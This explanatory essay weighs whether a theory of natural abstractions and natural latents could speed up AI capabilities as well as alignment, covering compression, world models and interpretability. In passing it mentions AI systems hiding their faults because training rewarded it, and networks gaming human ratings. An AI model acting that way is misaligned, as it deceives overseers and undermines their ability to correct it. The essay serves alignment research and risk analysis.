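# The risk that a theory of abstraction would advance AI capabilities

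## What is a theory of abstraction, and what is it for?

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what one needs to predict other things. A theory of abstraction would explain which summaries learners find, why they find those, and what form the summaries take inside the learner. The learner might be a person, a bacterium or a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted in training). Nobody has a complete theory. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, and David Lorell lead the attempt to build one, with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

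Wentworth and Lorell work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. They hope a theory of abstraction will let people find the concepts inside an AI system and use them to direct it. But some worry that the same theory might help someone else build a more capable system before anyone knows how to direct it. Judging that risk requires some understanding of the theory, which is usually introduced with the example of a box of gas.

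### Why learners summarise

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) point out in *Natural Abstractions*, an outside review of the research, that any learner is far smaller than the world around it and cannot track everything. This limit alone does not determine what to keep, since two learners could discard quite different things. For the gas, physics does determine what to keep.

The gas can be modelled as many tiny billiard balls. An observer measures only the first several digits of each ball's position, and every collision multiplies the error. The large-scale motion soon depends on digits far beyond those measured, which makes the forecast worthless. Better instruments extend the forecast only slightly. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, worked through the case of a pinball. Someone who knows its starting position to the precision of a single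 atom can predict its path to within a centimetre for fewer than 12 bounces, however intelligent they are.

Collisions do not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box, so a small error in the energy stays small. John Wentworth (2025) concludes in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that after a short time the best anyone can do is take those three numbers and apply the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the textbook formula for the distribution of molecular speeds at a given temperature. A human physicist and a superintelligence would settle on the same summary, because nothing else they could realistically know about the starting state would help them predict the gas's later state.

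Strictly speaking, the rest of the information survives, but in a useless form. *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* compares this to learning that two secret coin flips matched without learning how either coin landed. The post also gives a reason to think quantities like energy are rare. Suppose a rule that turns a million input bits into one output bit is chosen at random from all such rules. Someone who knows the rule and all but 50 of the input bits still faces 2^50 possible inputs (about a thousand trillion), and almost exactly half of them give a 1, so that person can predict the output no better than a coin toss. Nearly all rules behave this way, so a quantity that can be predicted from partial knowledge is unusual and worth noticing.

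The same point applies to solid objects. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth uses a water bottle as an example. It contains roughly a mole of particles (6 × 10^23), but about six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, or a few more if the lid is open. The gas is the easiest case, though, because it has exactly conserved quantities and is highly chaotic. How far the argument extends to dogs, governments or friendship is an empirical question.

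### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A natural abstraction is one that many different learners would arrive at in the same environment. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the world is full of them and that ordinary human concepts are mostly of this sort. Wentworth's project announcement, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), divides it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it.
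- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

"Far away" can mean distant in space or later in time. A gear contains a huge number of jiggling atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters for predicting the rest of the gearbox.

The favourite evidence is that children can usually learn what "dog" or "apple" means from a handful of examples. A one-megabyte picture is eight million bits, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for sorting such pictures into dogs and non-dogs, and finding the right one by brute force would take around 2^8,000,000 labelled pictures. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* infers that the child has ruled out nearly all the possible rules before hearing the word, by noticing patterns in unlabelled experience. Other people must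 have noticed the same patterns, or they couldn't use the word to communicate its meaning.

That is good evidence of convergence among humans. But humans share a brain design, and Jenner and colleagues count agreement between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

The evidence from neural networks is mixed. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites engineers' success in merging separate networks and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, which suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. But Jenner and colleagues list findings that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently on later tasks, and that networks learning a problem from group theory ended up with different representations even when researchers held the architecture and data order fixed. Most of these networks also learn from text and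 photographs that people made, so some of their agreement with human concepts may come from the data rather than from the world.

A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update accepts that natural abstractions exist but makes an exception for concepts that depend on how a particular mind works. "Love" and "humour" may be natural for humans and much less so for an AI. The gas example doesn't address this objection because it leaves out the minds involved by design. Wentworth has called the hypothesis an empirical claim from the beginning, and parts of it could hold for trees and temperatures but fail for the things people care about most.

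### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell needed an exact definition of a shared summary to prove anything about one, so they defined the natural latent. The definition works for any number of parts, but two are enough to show the idea.

Call the two parts X1 and X2. They might be two well-separated chunks of the gas. Λ, the Greek capital lambda, stands for the candidate summary. It is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. For Λ to be a natural latent it has to satisfy a condition called mediation:

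I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≈ 0

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits one learns about one thing by finding out another, and the upright bar means "given". In words: once one knows Λ, learning X1 adds almost nothing to what one can say about X2. (Wentworth and Lorell write the condition as a distance between two probability distributions, which for two parts comes to the same number.) Λ also has to satisfy redundancy:

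H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X2) ≤ ε

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about something, measured in bits, and ε is a small tolerance. So one can very nearly work out Λ from either X1 or X2 alone.

Either condition is easy to satisfy without the other. If Λ is a complete copy of X1, mediation holds trivially, but nobody could reconstruct all of Λ from X2. If Λ is always the number 7, anyone can recover it, but it accounts for none of the connection between the parts. Mediation requires Λ to contain everything the parts share, while redundancy excludes everything else. Temperature satisfies both conditions for the gas, because any chunk of reasonable size gives a good reading of it and distant chunks are close to independent once the temperature is known.

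The standard worked example is a bent coin. Someone flips it 1,000 times without knowing its bias, the chance that it lands heads. X1 is the first 500 flips, X2 is the second 500, and Λ is the bias.

When the bias is unknown, the halves carry information about each other, because 350 heads in the first half strongly suggests about 350 in the second. Once an observer knows that the bias is 0.7, the first half no longer helps predict the second, because the flips are independent given the bias. Mediation therefore holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because the share of heads in 500 flips typically differs from the true bias by at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.02. Either half alone therefore gives nearly the same estimate.

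Whether a natural latent exists depends on how one divides the system into parts. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* takes three single flips as the parts instead, and then no natural latent exists. Anything recoverable from a single flip would hold at most one bit, so it would have to be equivalent to that flip's own result, which the other two flips do not reveal.

Even with 500 flips in each half, the fit is approximate, because 500 flips fix only the first one or two of the bias's infinitely many digits. Each half can recover a coarsely rounded bias almost every time, but that value doesn't account for everything the halves share. Finer rounding accounts for more of it but makes the value harder to recover from each half. The observed share of heads can't replace the bias either. Anyone who knows the total count and every flip but one can calculate the missing flip, so the flips are no longer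 independent. A reply under *Natural Latents: The Math* makes this point about die rolls, and the remedy there is to draw a value at random from the range of biases that the data leave plausible. This adds a little noise, which prevents the missing flip from being calculated exactly.

The definition is useful mainly because it leads to a theorem about translation. Suppose Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is another quantity that can be recovered from either part alone. Then Λ determines Λ′. The intuition is that X1 and X2 each fix the value of Λ′, and Λ accounts for everything they have in common, so Λ must fix the value of Λ′ too.

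Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of this, using a coin and two batches of 1,000 flips. Λ is the coin's bias, and Λ′ is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Another writer later rederived the theorem in *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms*, using algebra instead of the original diagrams.

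Two agents, Alice and Bob, might make the same predictions about X1 and X2 but explain them with different internal variables. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable Bob might use that also accounts for the whole connection between X1 and X2. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob might use X1 or X2 itself as his variable, so Alice's must be recoverable from either one alone. Alignment researchers might care about this guarantee because, if Alice is a human and Bob is an AI, it means the human's variable can be computed from the AI's.

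The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts and a natural latent exists for those parts. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the information is present in Bob's variable, not that it is easy to extract.

Nothing so far shows that real learners use natural latents. One argument that they do is based on limited memory. Suppose Alice draws purple and green lines on a sheet of paper and passes only the green ones to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. Carol has watched Alice draw and will have to answer questions about Bob's picture, but she doesn't know in advance what they will be. The least she can remember without losing anything useful is the green lines, which are the natural latent between the two pictures.

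The argument is plausible for small summaries and less so for large ones. It implies that the concept "dog" should include everything that dogs in general have in common, including a consensus genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which no dog owner knows. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* acknowledges that it is an open question why people nonetheless organise their thinking around such concepts.

### What the theory is for

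Interpretability is AI research that tries to work out what is going on inside a trained network. Researchers have to decide what counts as a unit of meaning, such as a single neuron or a direction in the space of neuron activity. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth complained that such units kept turning out to stand for several unrelated things at once. He attributed this to researchers choosing a structure because it is easy to measure and then treating it as the network's own unit, when they should be working out what the units are from the network and its training environment.

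A theory of abstraction is meant to work that out. The hope is to prove what Wentworth calls a "grand theorem", that certain structures in any trained or evolved system will come to correspond to natural abstractions in its environment. If structures in the brain and structures in a network both correspond to the same features of the world, those features can be used to translate between them. The 2021 announcement described the finished product as a thermometer for abstractions, a tool that could be pointed at an environment and would return the abstractions there in a standard format.

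In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed a way to use the dictionary, which he called "Just Retarget the Search". The "search" is a process inside the AI that takes a goal and looks for ways to reach it. People would first find the AI's internal concept for the goal they want it to have, such as "what the user intends". They would translate that concept into human terms, preferably mathematical ones, to check that it means what they think it means. Then they would find the search process and rewire it to use this concept as its goal.

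The work still has a purpose if AI systems learn human-like concepts anyway, as the hypothesis says they will, because a system can have a concept without aiming at it. In the 2023 plan, Wentworth expects this convergence, more or less, but gives only about a 10% chance that simply rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear will produce an aligned system. Human raters make predictable mistakes, and a network trained on their ratings can learn to produce whatever earns a high rating, even when the rating is wrong.

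Retargeting would get round this by setting the goal directly. It would not tell anyone which goal to set, and Wentworth does not think it is robust enough in its current form to try on a superintelligence. It also assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that capable AI systems contain a general search process whose goal can be swapped. Commenters under the post strongly disputed the second assumption. One gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which searches quickly because it has many shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win. Those shortcuts would be useless if its goal were instead to end up with as many pawns as possible.

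The reply is that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide in a maze whatever the destination. The exchange did not settle the empirical question of which kind of shortcut dominates in powerful AI systems.

Wentworth works on abstraction because he thinks most plans that are not otherwise doomed will get stuck there. The case for the theory therefore does not depend on retargeting, which he describes as a median plan among many. The work is far from finished. By the end of 2025 Wentworth was calling natural latents a first foothold, and he and Lorell had moved their main effort to looking for the next one.

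### Capabilities, spillover and dual-use

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whatever its goals or its users' goals. Capabilities spillover (some writers say "capabilities externality") is an increase in capabilities that results from research meant to make AI safer. Dual-use is a broader term for anything that people can use both for its intended protective purpose and for one that raises risk. *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* compares interpretability to the Apollo programme, in which landing a rocket on a chosen spot on the Moon took much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The post suggests that a company that can see inside its models may also see what limits their performance.

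A theory of abstraction is an obvious candidate for the same treatment. Wentworth wrote in the 2021 announcement that the natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, would "dramatically simplify AI and AI alignment in particular". He meant this as a reason to do the project, not as a warning, but simplifying AI would also benefit capabilities. A tool for measuring abstractions might interest engineers training new models as much as researchers checking existing ones.

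Spillover is a problem only if capabilities that outrun alignment raise the chance of catastrophe. Wentworth comes nearest to stating this premise in the 2023 plan, in a passage about trial and error. Engineers make most technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and problems that can be solved this way will get solved anyway. According to Wentworth, artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) threatens humanity's existence only if this process fails in some way. For example, the system might hide its faults, perhaps because training rewarded it for hiding them, or its abilities might grow so fast that people get only one attempt.

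The passage is about which problems to work on and does not mention pace, but a short inference connects the two. Problems that can't be solved by trial and error require slower research, and that research has less time if capabilities arrive sooner. Not everyone accepts the premise, and those who do can still disagree about how much any single theory would change the timing.

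## How could such a theory make AI systems more capable?

With a finished theory of abstraction, engineers would know what kind of summary a learner should look for. They could write a training objective that rewards a network for finding such summaries, or design a network with the right structure built in. They could give a system a compact world model (the part that predicts how its environment behaves) and let the system use that model to plan and reuse it for new tasks. Or they could understand an existing network well enough to shrink it or fix its faults. All four rely on the same saving, which is easy to count in a small example.

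### What a good summary saves

Suppose a system has 20 parts, each either on or off. The parts have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a learner with no information about how the parts are related has to estimate a probability for each one. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the last follows from the others, which leaves 1,048,575 numbers to learn.

Now suppose a single hidden switch accounts for everything the parts have in common, so that they are independent given its position. The learner needs one number for the chance that the switch is on. For each part it needs two more: the chance that the part is on when the switch is on, and the chance that the part is on when the switch is off. That makes 1 + 2 × 20 = 41 numbers, fewer by a factor of 25,575.

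Estimating fewer numbers takes less data. After 2,000 observations, the learner with the full table has seen at most 2,000 of the million or so combinations and has no data on the other 99.8%. If the switch is on half the time, the same observations give the other learner about 1,000 examples of each position, enough to estimate each part's chance with a typical error of less than 0.02. This learner has to infer the switch's position each time, but it can do so from a few parts because the switch is a natural latent. If each part matches the switch 90% of the time, a majority vote among any ten parts is right about 99.9% of the time.

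Knowing about the switch helps the learner reach its best possible performance faster and with fewer resources. It doesn't improve that best possible performance, because with unlimited data the full table would give exactly the same predictions.

The factor of 25,575 also greatly overstates what a theory could add, because no practical AI system learns a full table. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 pieces, so even a language model with a trillion (10^12) adjustable numbers can predict text only by exploiting structure. For the 20 parts, an ordinary statistical model that predicts each part from a weighted sum of the earlier ones needs 210 numbers and would fit roughly. Knowing about the switch would reduce that count about fivefold. A small neural network could fit better than the weighted-sum model by forming its own internal estimate of the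 switch.

The relevant comparison is between a network that has to learn the switch on its own and one whose designers knew to look for a switch. Nobody knows how much the two would differ on realistic data.

### Rewarding the right summary

Developers train most large networks to predict something, such as the next word, and the networks form useful internal summaries of the data during training. Researchers in representation learning, a branch of machine learning, study how systems turn raw data into summaries that are useful for later tasks, and they already try to shape those summaries through the training objective. A theory of abstraction might give them a better objective.

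An engineer would split the data into parts and have the network compute a summary from each part. The training loss would include one penalty when the summaries disagree and another when the parts still help to predict each other after the summary is known. These penalties correspond to the redundancy and mediation conditions for a natural latent, respectively.

In *Research Agenda* (September 2025), Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher whose work builds on Wentworth and Lorell's, expects that machine learning could find the abstractions in a straightforward way once someone has the right formal definitions of shared information.

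Applying a definition can still take a great deal of computation. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, the first of Ruthenis's follow-up posts, sets out a procedure for separating shared information from the rest. One lists every subset of the variables, extracts whatever all the members of each subset have in common, and then removes the duplicates. Twenty variables have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, the same as the number of entries to learn in the full table, so anyone who followed the procedure literally would lose the saving at the first step. A practical version would need a shortcut that the definition doesn't supply.

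Someone also has to choose the parts. In the bent coin example, two batches of 500 flips have an approximate natural latent but three single flips have none, so a bad split would leave the network with nothing useful to find. Ruthenis describes a circular problem in choosing the parts. A system needs many samples of the same variables to learn an abstraction, but it already needs to have some abstractions to recognise that two pieces of data are samples of the same thing. In September 2025 Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to solve this problem.

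### Building the structure in

An engineer might prefer to build the structure into the network's wiring. For the 20 parts, the network would have one central unit connected to each part and no connections between the parts. It would have 41 adjustable numbers and couldn't learn spurious direct links between the parts.

The theory would have to supply a much more general layout for the real world. Ruthenis proposes a hierarchy in which information common to many things sits above information specific to a few. In a toy shop's stock list, for example, the top level holds what all the products share, the next level holds what all the toys share, and the level below has separate entries for toy cars and construction toys. The entry for a LEGO car uses information from both.

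A hierarchy like this is hard to specify in advance, partly because its levels are uneven. Life on Earth is organised into cells, organisms and societies, which Mars lacks, so no fixed number of levels would suit both planets. The links between data and concepts also keep changing. A light-sensitive cell in the eye might respond to a dog one moment and a lamp post the next, depending on where its owner is looking. Ruthenis calls the ability to recognise a familiar structure despite such changes "truesight", and had a conceptual account of it but no settled mathematics.

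It isn't clear that a better layout for a world model would matter much. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form by itself inside a network trained on enough text, video and 3D simulation. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought it would take an entirely new architecture. A theory of how to organise a world model could be very valuable to AI companies if LeCun is right, but they may never need one if DeepMind and OpenAI are.

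### Planning with a reusable world model

Good summaries can also reduce the computation needed for planning. Suppose a planner has ten possible actions at each of 12 steps, which gives a trillion possible plans. If it first compares outlines made of three larger stages, with ten options for each stage, there are only 1,000 outlines. It then works out the details of the best one by searching 10,000 four-step sequences for each stage, which brings the total to 31,000 candidates.

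Like the full table, this exaggerates the gain, because real planners discard most bad plans early. It also works only if the planner can fill in each stage without considering many details of the others, which a good abstraction would allow.

Ruthenis gives the example of forecasting how one company will fare, which requires knowing the state of the economy but not how the economy affects other companies. More generally, a forecaster needs to know about the levels above the thing of interest and can ignore most of what lies alongside it.

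The same model could answer questions that nobody had in mind when training it. In another of Ruthenis's examples, a machine made of gears and pulleys, one could change how people manufacture gears, at a high level of the hierarchy, and then work out how the machine's modules would interact. A system that had learned about gears from one machine could apply that knowledge to the next, which machine-learning researchers call transfer.

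Someone with a world model this good might be close to having a capable agent. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that general-purpose search is probably fairly simple, since it is mostly a principled way of drawing on knowledge the world model already contains. If so, building the world model is the main obstacle to a capable agent, and a theory that makes world models easier to build would remove it.

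AI agents could also practise inside a world model. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) points out that agents have repeatedly overtaken people in areas where practice takes little time or money, such as Go, competition mathematics and programming contests. But robots break, and laboratory experiments can take weeks. A model accurate enough to stand in for reality would make practice quick and inexpensive in robotics and science too.

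To do any of this, a planner needs to know both what its summaries are and how they change over time. Natural latents help much less with the second. They might show that temperature and volume belong in a law about gases, for example, but they don't supply the law. Wentworth's 2025 update still lists the relationships between high-level variables among the unsolved problems.

### Reading and repairing a trained network

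The last route is to improve a network that already works. If engineers knew its real units of meaning, they could look for duplicate parts to remove and trace a recurring mistake to the concept responsible. If they compressed a network to a tenth of its size, it would cost roughly a tenth as much to run, and a company could run ten times as many copies on the same chips.

Researchers can already make some edits to language models with a method called ROME, which looks for a component that seems to store a particular fact and changes the fact with a small mathematical adjustment. *The Plan − 2023 Version* uses ROME as a concrete baseline for imagining how people might retarget an AI's search. Wentworth says ROME doesn't work very robustly because the components it edits stand for several things at once. A theory that identified better units would let an alignment researcher edit a goal more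 reliably, but a company could use the same technique to correct facts or improve a skill.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much this would help. In one forum exchange, an optimist imagined that fully interpreting GPT-4 might make it obvious how to build a more powerful model with far less computation. In the best case, the network would separate cleanly into a world model, a planner and a slot for the goal, and engineers could enlarge the world model alone. The optimist thought this exact outcome was probably unrealistic.

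Another participant doubted that even a complete understanding of a GPT model would make training much more efficient, and thought the same effort spent on ordinary capabilities research would achieve vastly more. They argued that knowing how a network generalises is different from knowing how to save computation. This is plausible for training but less convincing for compression, where engineers need to know which parts of a trained network they can remove.

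Compression may also need a less complete theory than alignment does. Wentworth argues that approximate units of meaning are good enough for alignment as long as the approximation doesn't break down completely in some situation. The analogy is a Soviet factory that planners judged by the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of useless thumbtacks. A company could sell a compressed model that works on 99% of requests and fails on strange ones, but someone rewriting the goal of a very powerful system needs the units to work in the strange cases too. Wentworth doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows that an incomplete theory could be useful for capabilities before anyone could rely on it for alignment.

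### The shortest description of the world

Ruthenis has made the most direct public argument that a theory of abstraction would be powerful, as part of a plan for making AI safer. Ruthenis wants to build a world model that has no agent attached and that people can read much as they would read large, unfamiliar software. They could then use it to find what they need to survive more dangerous AI, such as a way to enhance human intelligence or a solution to alignment.

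The argument starts from the claim that the parts of most systems are nearly independent once one knows the system's high-level state. Whatever the parts share can therefore be stored once, in a higher-level variable, instead of in every part. For example, suppose three records contain ten bits each, and six of those bits are the same in all three. Storing the records separately takes 30 bits, but storing the six shared bits once, plus the other four bits of each record, takes 18.

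Repeating this at every level produces a hierarchy in which no piece of information appears twice. According to Ruthenis, this hierarchy is the shortest description of the world that loses no information. A strong enough compression program, given a large and varied collection of data, would have to find the hierarchy to compress the data as much as possible. Ruthenis's example of such a collection is the Pile, a big public collection of text.

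Conversely, an efficient method for finding the hierarchy gives you a very good compressor, and therefore a very good predictor. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event to which the model assigned probability p, so an event takes 1 bit if its assigned probability was one half and only 0.15 bits if it was 90%. For the 20 parts and their hidden switch, a code that treats every part separately needs 20 bits, while one that uses the switch needs about 10.4 on average, with 1 for the switch and 0.47 for each part.

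Developers train language models to minimise this same quantity, averaged over huge amounts of text. A method that compressed text much better than today's models would therefore predict text better than they do. Ruthenis describes specific ideas for sufficiently powerful compression algorithms as "obviously dual-use".

The argument has gaps, and Ruthenis has pointed out one of the biggest. Some information belongs to a group of variables without belonging to any member of it. For example, you can't tell from either of two fair coin flips alone whether they match, but you can from both together. If the hierarchy includes "match" as a separate variable, it takes three bits to describe two bits of information, so it is no longer the shortest description. Many interesting high-level facts seem to be like this. You can't tell from any single atom of a dog that it is part of a dog. Ruthenis has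 a tentative idea for fixing the problem but warns that the idea may be confused.

A short description may also be very hard to find. No program can find the shortest description of every possible file, so the plan depends on the world being unusually easy to compress. Ruthenis's evidence for this is that human brains seem to build hierarchical world models with reasonable resources. That shows that some efficient method exists, at least for models as good as ours, but not that a theory of abstraction would lead anyone to it.

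A commenter who has published on program induction, the automatic construction of programs that explain data, thought the plan would need a revolution in that field. Researchers there have been proposing hierarchical representations for decades, and the commenter couldn't see what Ruthenis would do differently. Ruthenis replied that big advances often come from tools developed in another field, and listed weather forecasting, materials science and financial trading among the areas that any general advance in modelling would transform. Ruthenis was defending the plan's feasibility, but these examples are also reasons why a company might want the result.

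Another commenter brought up a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that a more powerful predictor must be more complicated. Ruthenis answered that complicated things can still be well organised. Wikipedia is far too big for anyone to hold in mind, but people find their way around it easily. The theorem still limits what a theory of abstraction could do for capabilities, because a few simple equations couldn't replace everything a large network learns from data. They could only help the network learn faster or store what it has learned more neatly.

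### Adding reinforcement learning

Ruthenis hopes to avoid the dangers of agents by building only a world model. The plan requires better prediction than the best existing systems can manage. One commenter liked the idea but worried that someone could connect the improved predictor to reinforcement learning, which trains a system to act by rewarding it for good results. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions inside its world model before taking them. A much better world model would make such a system much better at achieving whatever goals it has.

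Ruthenis agreed that the algorithms would be dual-use. The commenter then asked how anyone could prevent this, given that developers had "basically instantly" used reinforcement learning to turn transformers, the networks behind modern language models, into agents. "Instantly" is an exaggeration, since Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and reinforcement learning became standard in training language models about five years later. But developers did succeed, and nothing about the transformer itself prevented it.

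Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubted that one could leave the agent out. A system could keep learning about the world without end, even about details as minor as the wrinkles in shirts. Byrnes thinks it needs to want something in order to decide what is worth learning. Ruthenis replied that people could decide this themselves, by choosing the training data and by asking the finished model to combine its concepts in useful ways.

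Spillover is a concern whether Byrnes or Ruthenis is right. On Byrnes's view, a world model without an agent would stay fairly weak, so anyone who wanted a strong one would have a reason to add reinforcement learning from the start. Ruthenis thinks the model could become powerful on its own, in which case the danger would come from whoever added an agent later.

Byrnes, who is always begging people not to reverse-engineer the neocortex, the part of the brain that does much of our perceiving and reasoning, also noted the irony that Ruthenis's project would end up somewhere similar if it succeeded. Another commenter had once thought world models were a good route to AGI, and suggested that this might count against the safety of world models.

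### Would a theory add power or only visibility?

The main reason to doubt that a theory of abstraction would make AI systems more capable is that they have become very capable without one. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge.

Wentworth reads this history differently in the 2023 plan. On this reading, early AI researchers wrote their own concepts into their programs without finding out which concepts suited the problem, and the programs failed. Later researchers found ways for a system to discover natural concepts through brute-force optimisation, but people couldn't see those concepts. Wentworth thinks the ideal next step would be to make them visible.

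If networks already have the right concepts, a theory that identifies those concepts helps people understand the networks without making them much more capable. Wentworth doesn't make this argument about capabilities, but it follows from that reading. Ruthenis has also said that large language models already learn approximately the structure that the standalone world model would need.

The argument is a good reply to the claim that a theory would give networks concepts they lack, but a weaker reply to the claim that it would let them learn concepts with less training. A network that finds the hidden switch after a thousand examples has the same concept as one that needs a million, but it costs far less to train. A developer could spend the savings on a bigger model.

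A readable system may also be unable to compete with an unreadable one. Ruthenis is encouraged that people can examine their own concepts, such as "cat" or "tree". One commenter replied that even experts can't consciously access much of what they know. Fluent speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and good scientists often can't explain their sense of which ideas are promising. A world model that people understood only as well as they understand their own would leave out a lot of this knowledge. The commenter guessed, "with huge uncertainty", that the loss would equal about four generations of progress, so an interpretable world model taken from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6.

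Nobody has measured this, and the commenter called it a wild guess. Ruthenis expects the overhead of translating a model into readable form to be roughly fixed, so it would matter less as models grew. Even if the guess is correct, it applies only to people who insist on a readable result. A company that cared only about performance could use the same theory to train a better network and leave it unreadable. The estimate is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that Ruthenis's finished product would be competitive than to think the methods behind it would be harmless.

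One commenter also objected that computing power grows exponentially while the supply of skilled researchers doesn't, so a company gets more from enlarging a system it doesn't understand than from paying people to design one it does. Ruthenis replied that the process would be automatic except for the final step, in which people make sense of the result. The commenter doubted that anyone could automate so much before AI could do AI research by itself. On that view, a theory of abstraction would become useful to capabilities researchers only once AI could do their research for them, when they would need the theory least.

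Wentworth's 2025 update, however, claims that engineering typically works well in exactly those fields where people already understand the theory well, and that trial and error tends to go badly unless theory has narrowed the search. Wentworth offers this as a reason for alignment researchers to work on foundations. The obvious inference for capabilities is that if theory makes engineering work, a theory of what networks learn should help the people who build them.

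Engineers have made enormous progress in AI with little theory of what their networks learn, which seems to count against the claim that a theory would make AI more capable. They may have managed without one because they can try a change and see within days whether test scores went up. Trial and error works less well in alignment, where a system may hide its faults, so theory has more to contribute there. Capabilities researchers would still benefit, because each failed experiment on a large model uses money and computing time, and even a rough guide to which ideas won't work would save some of both.

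## Could the results published so far be used that way?

The results published so far are a long way from anything that could train a better model. They describe in some detail what a good summary looks like, but they offer very little help in computing one. Researchers might produce four kinds of result about a system like the earlier example of 20 on/off parts and their hidden switch.

| Result | What it does with the 20 parts | Use for alignment | Use for capabilities |
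|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Establishes that a switch exists and that good learners will agree on it | Shows whether people could translate an AI's concepts in principle | Very little |
| Test | Scores a switch that somebody has proposed | Checks whether a supposed concept inside an AI is a real unit | Helps engineers compare training methods |
| Finder | Locates the switch inside a trained network | Supplies a concept to read or to set as a goal | Helps engineers compress and repair networks |
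| Learner | Works out the switch quickly from raw observations | Might produce a model that people can read | Cuts the data and computing time that training needs |

The finder would make the biggest difference to alignment, because nobody can direct an AI toward a concept they can't locate, while the learner would make the biggest difference to capabilities. The categories also overlap. If a test takes little enough compute to run millions of times, engineers can train a network to score well on it, and the test then serves as part of the learner.

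### Proofs and tests

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, an early result, is purely a proof. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line, each hearing only the player before. The amount of information a player has about the original message can't increase as the message moves down the line. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and any information left after that passes from player to player without loss.

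Suppose the message in a game of telephone is a single yes or no, and each player mishears it 1% of the time. The first listener has 0.92 bits of information about the message, and the hundredth has 0.013. If every player heard and repeated it perfectly, the hundredth would still have the whole bit. Information about the total energy of a box of gas is preserved in the same way.

Wentworth was excited about the theorem because it seemed to make abstractions easier to compute. Writing out directly how one chunk of a chair depends on another requires listing every combination of states of the little patches of wood involved, which comes to 10^30 entries for 30 patches with ten states each. Looking for a quantity that is exactly equal in both chunks means solving equations, which is often hard but much more feasible.

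Jenner and colleagues thought the theorem showed much less than this. It covers only information that survives at infinite distance, while most useful concepts matter over moderate distances. For example, a gear's rotation matters to somebody standing next to it, but noise wipes out the information about it long before it could reach another galaxy.

The work on natural latents adds a way to test any proposed summary by measuring, in bits, how far it falls short of mediation and of redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the uncertainty remaining in a translation is at most the mediation shortfall plus twice the redundancy shortfall.

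Running the test can be hard, as Wentworth and Lorell's own coin calculation shows. Their program worked through about a million cases, one for every pair of head counts in the two batches of 1,000 flips. This was enough because the number of heads is all that matters about a batch. Without that shortcut, the program would have had to work through 2^2,000 possible pairs of batches, a number with 603 digits. The test took little computation because they already had a good summary of the data. Nobody has such a convenient summary for two halves of a photograph, so an engineer would have to train a network to estimate what the halves share, which is much of the work the theory was supposed to save.

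The test can also give different answers about the same system, depending on how the system is described. Jenner and colleagues imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of a certain point. The position of one particle reveals which side the other is on, so the two positions share information. But physicists also describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and those two numbers may share no information. The theory gives no reason to prefer either description.

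### Scoring a whole set of concepts

A natural latent is a single summary. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat, another alignment researcher, published a theory called condensation that deals with a collection of concepts at once. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with several questions at a time, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

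Suppose the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explain differential equations. When a guest asks about both subjects, the clerk has to carry two copies of that explanation. It is better to put the explanation in its own notebook, tagged with both subjects. A natural latent roughly corresponds to the case with only one shared notebook.

Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) calculates the saving in a smaller example. A coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing each word separately takes two bits per word, so answering a question about two of the words requires reading four bits, although the two words hold only three bits between them because they share a topic. Storing the topic once, filed under all three words, reduces the amount read to three bits.

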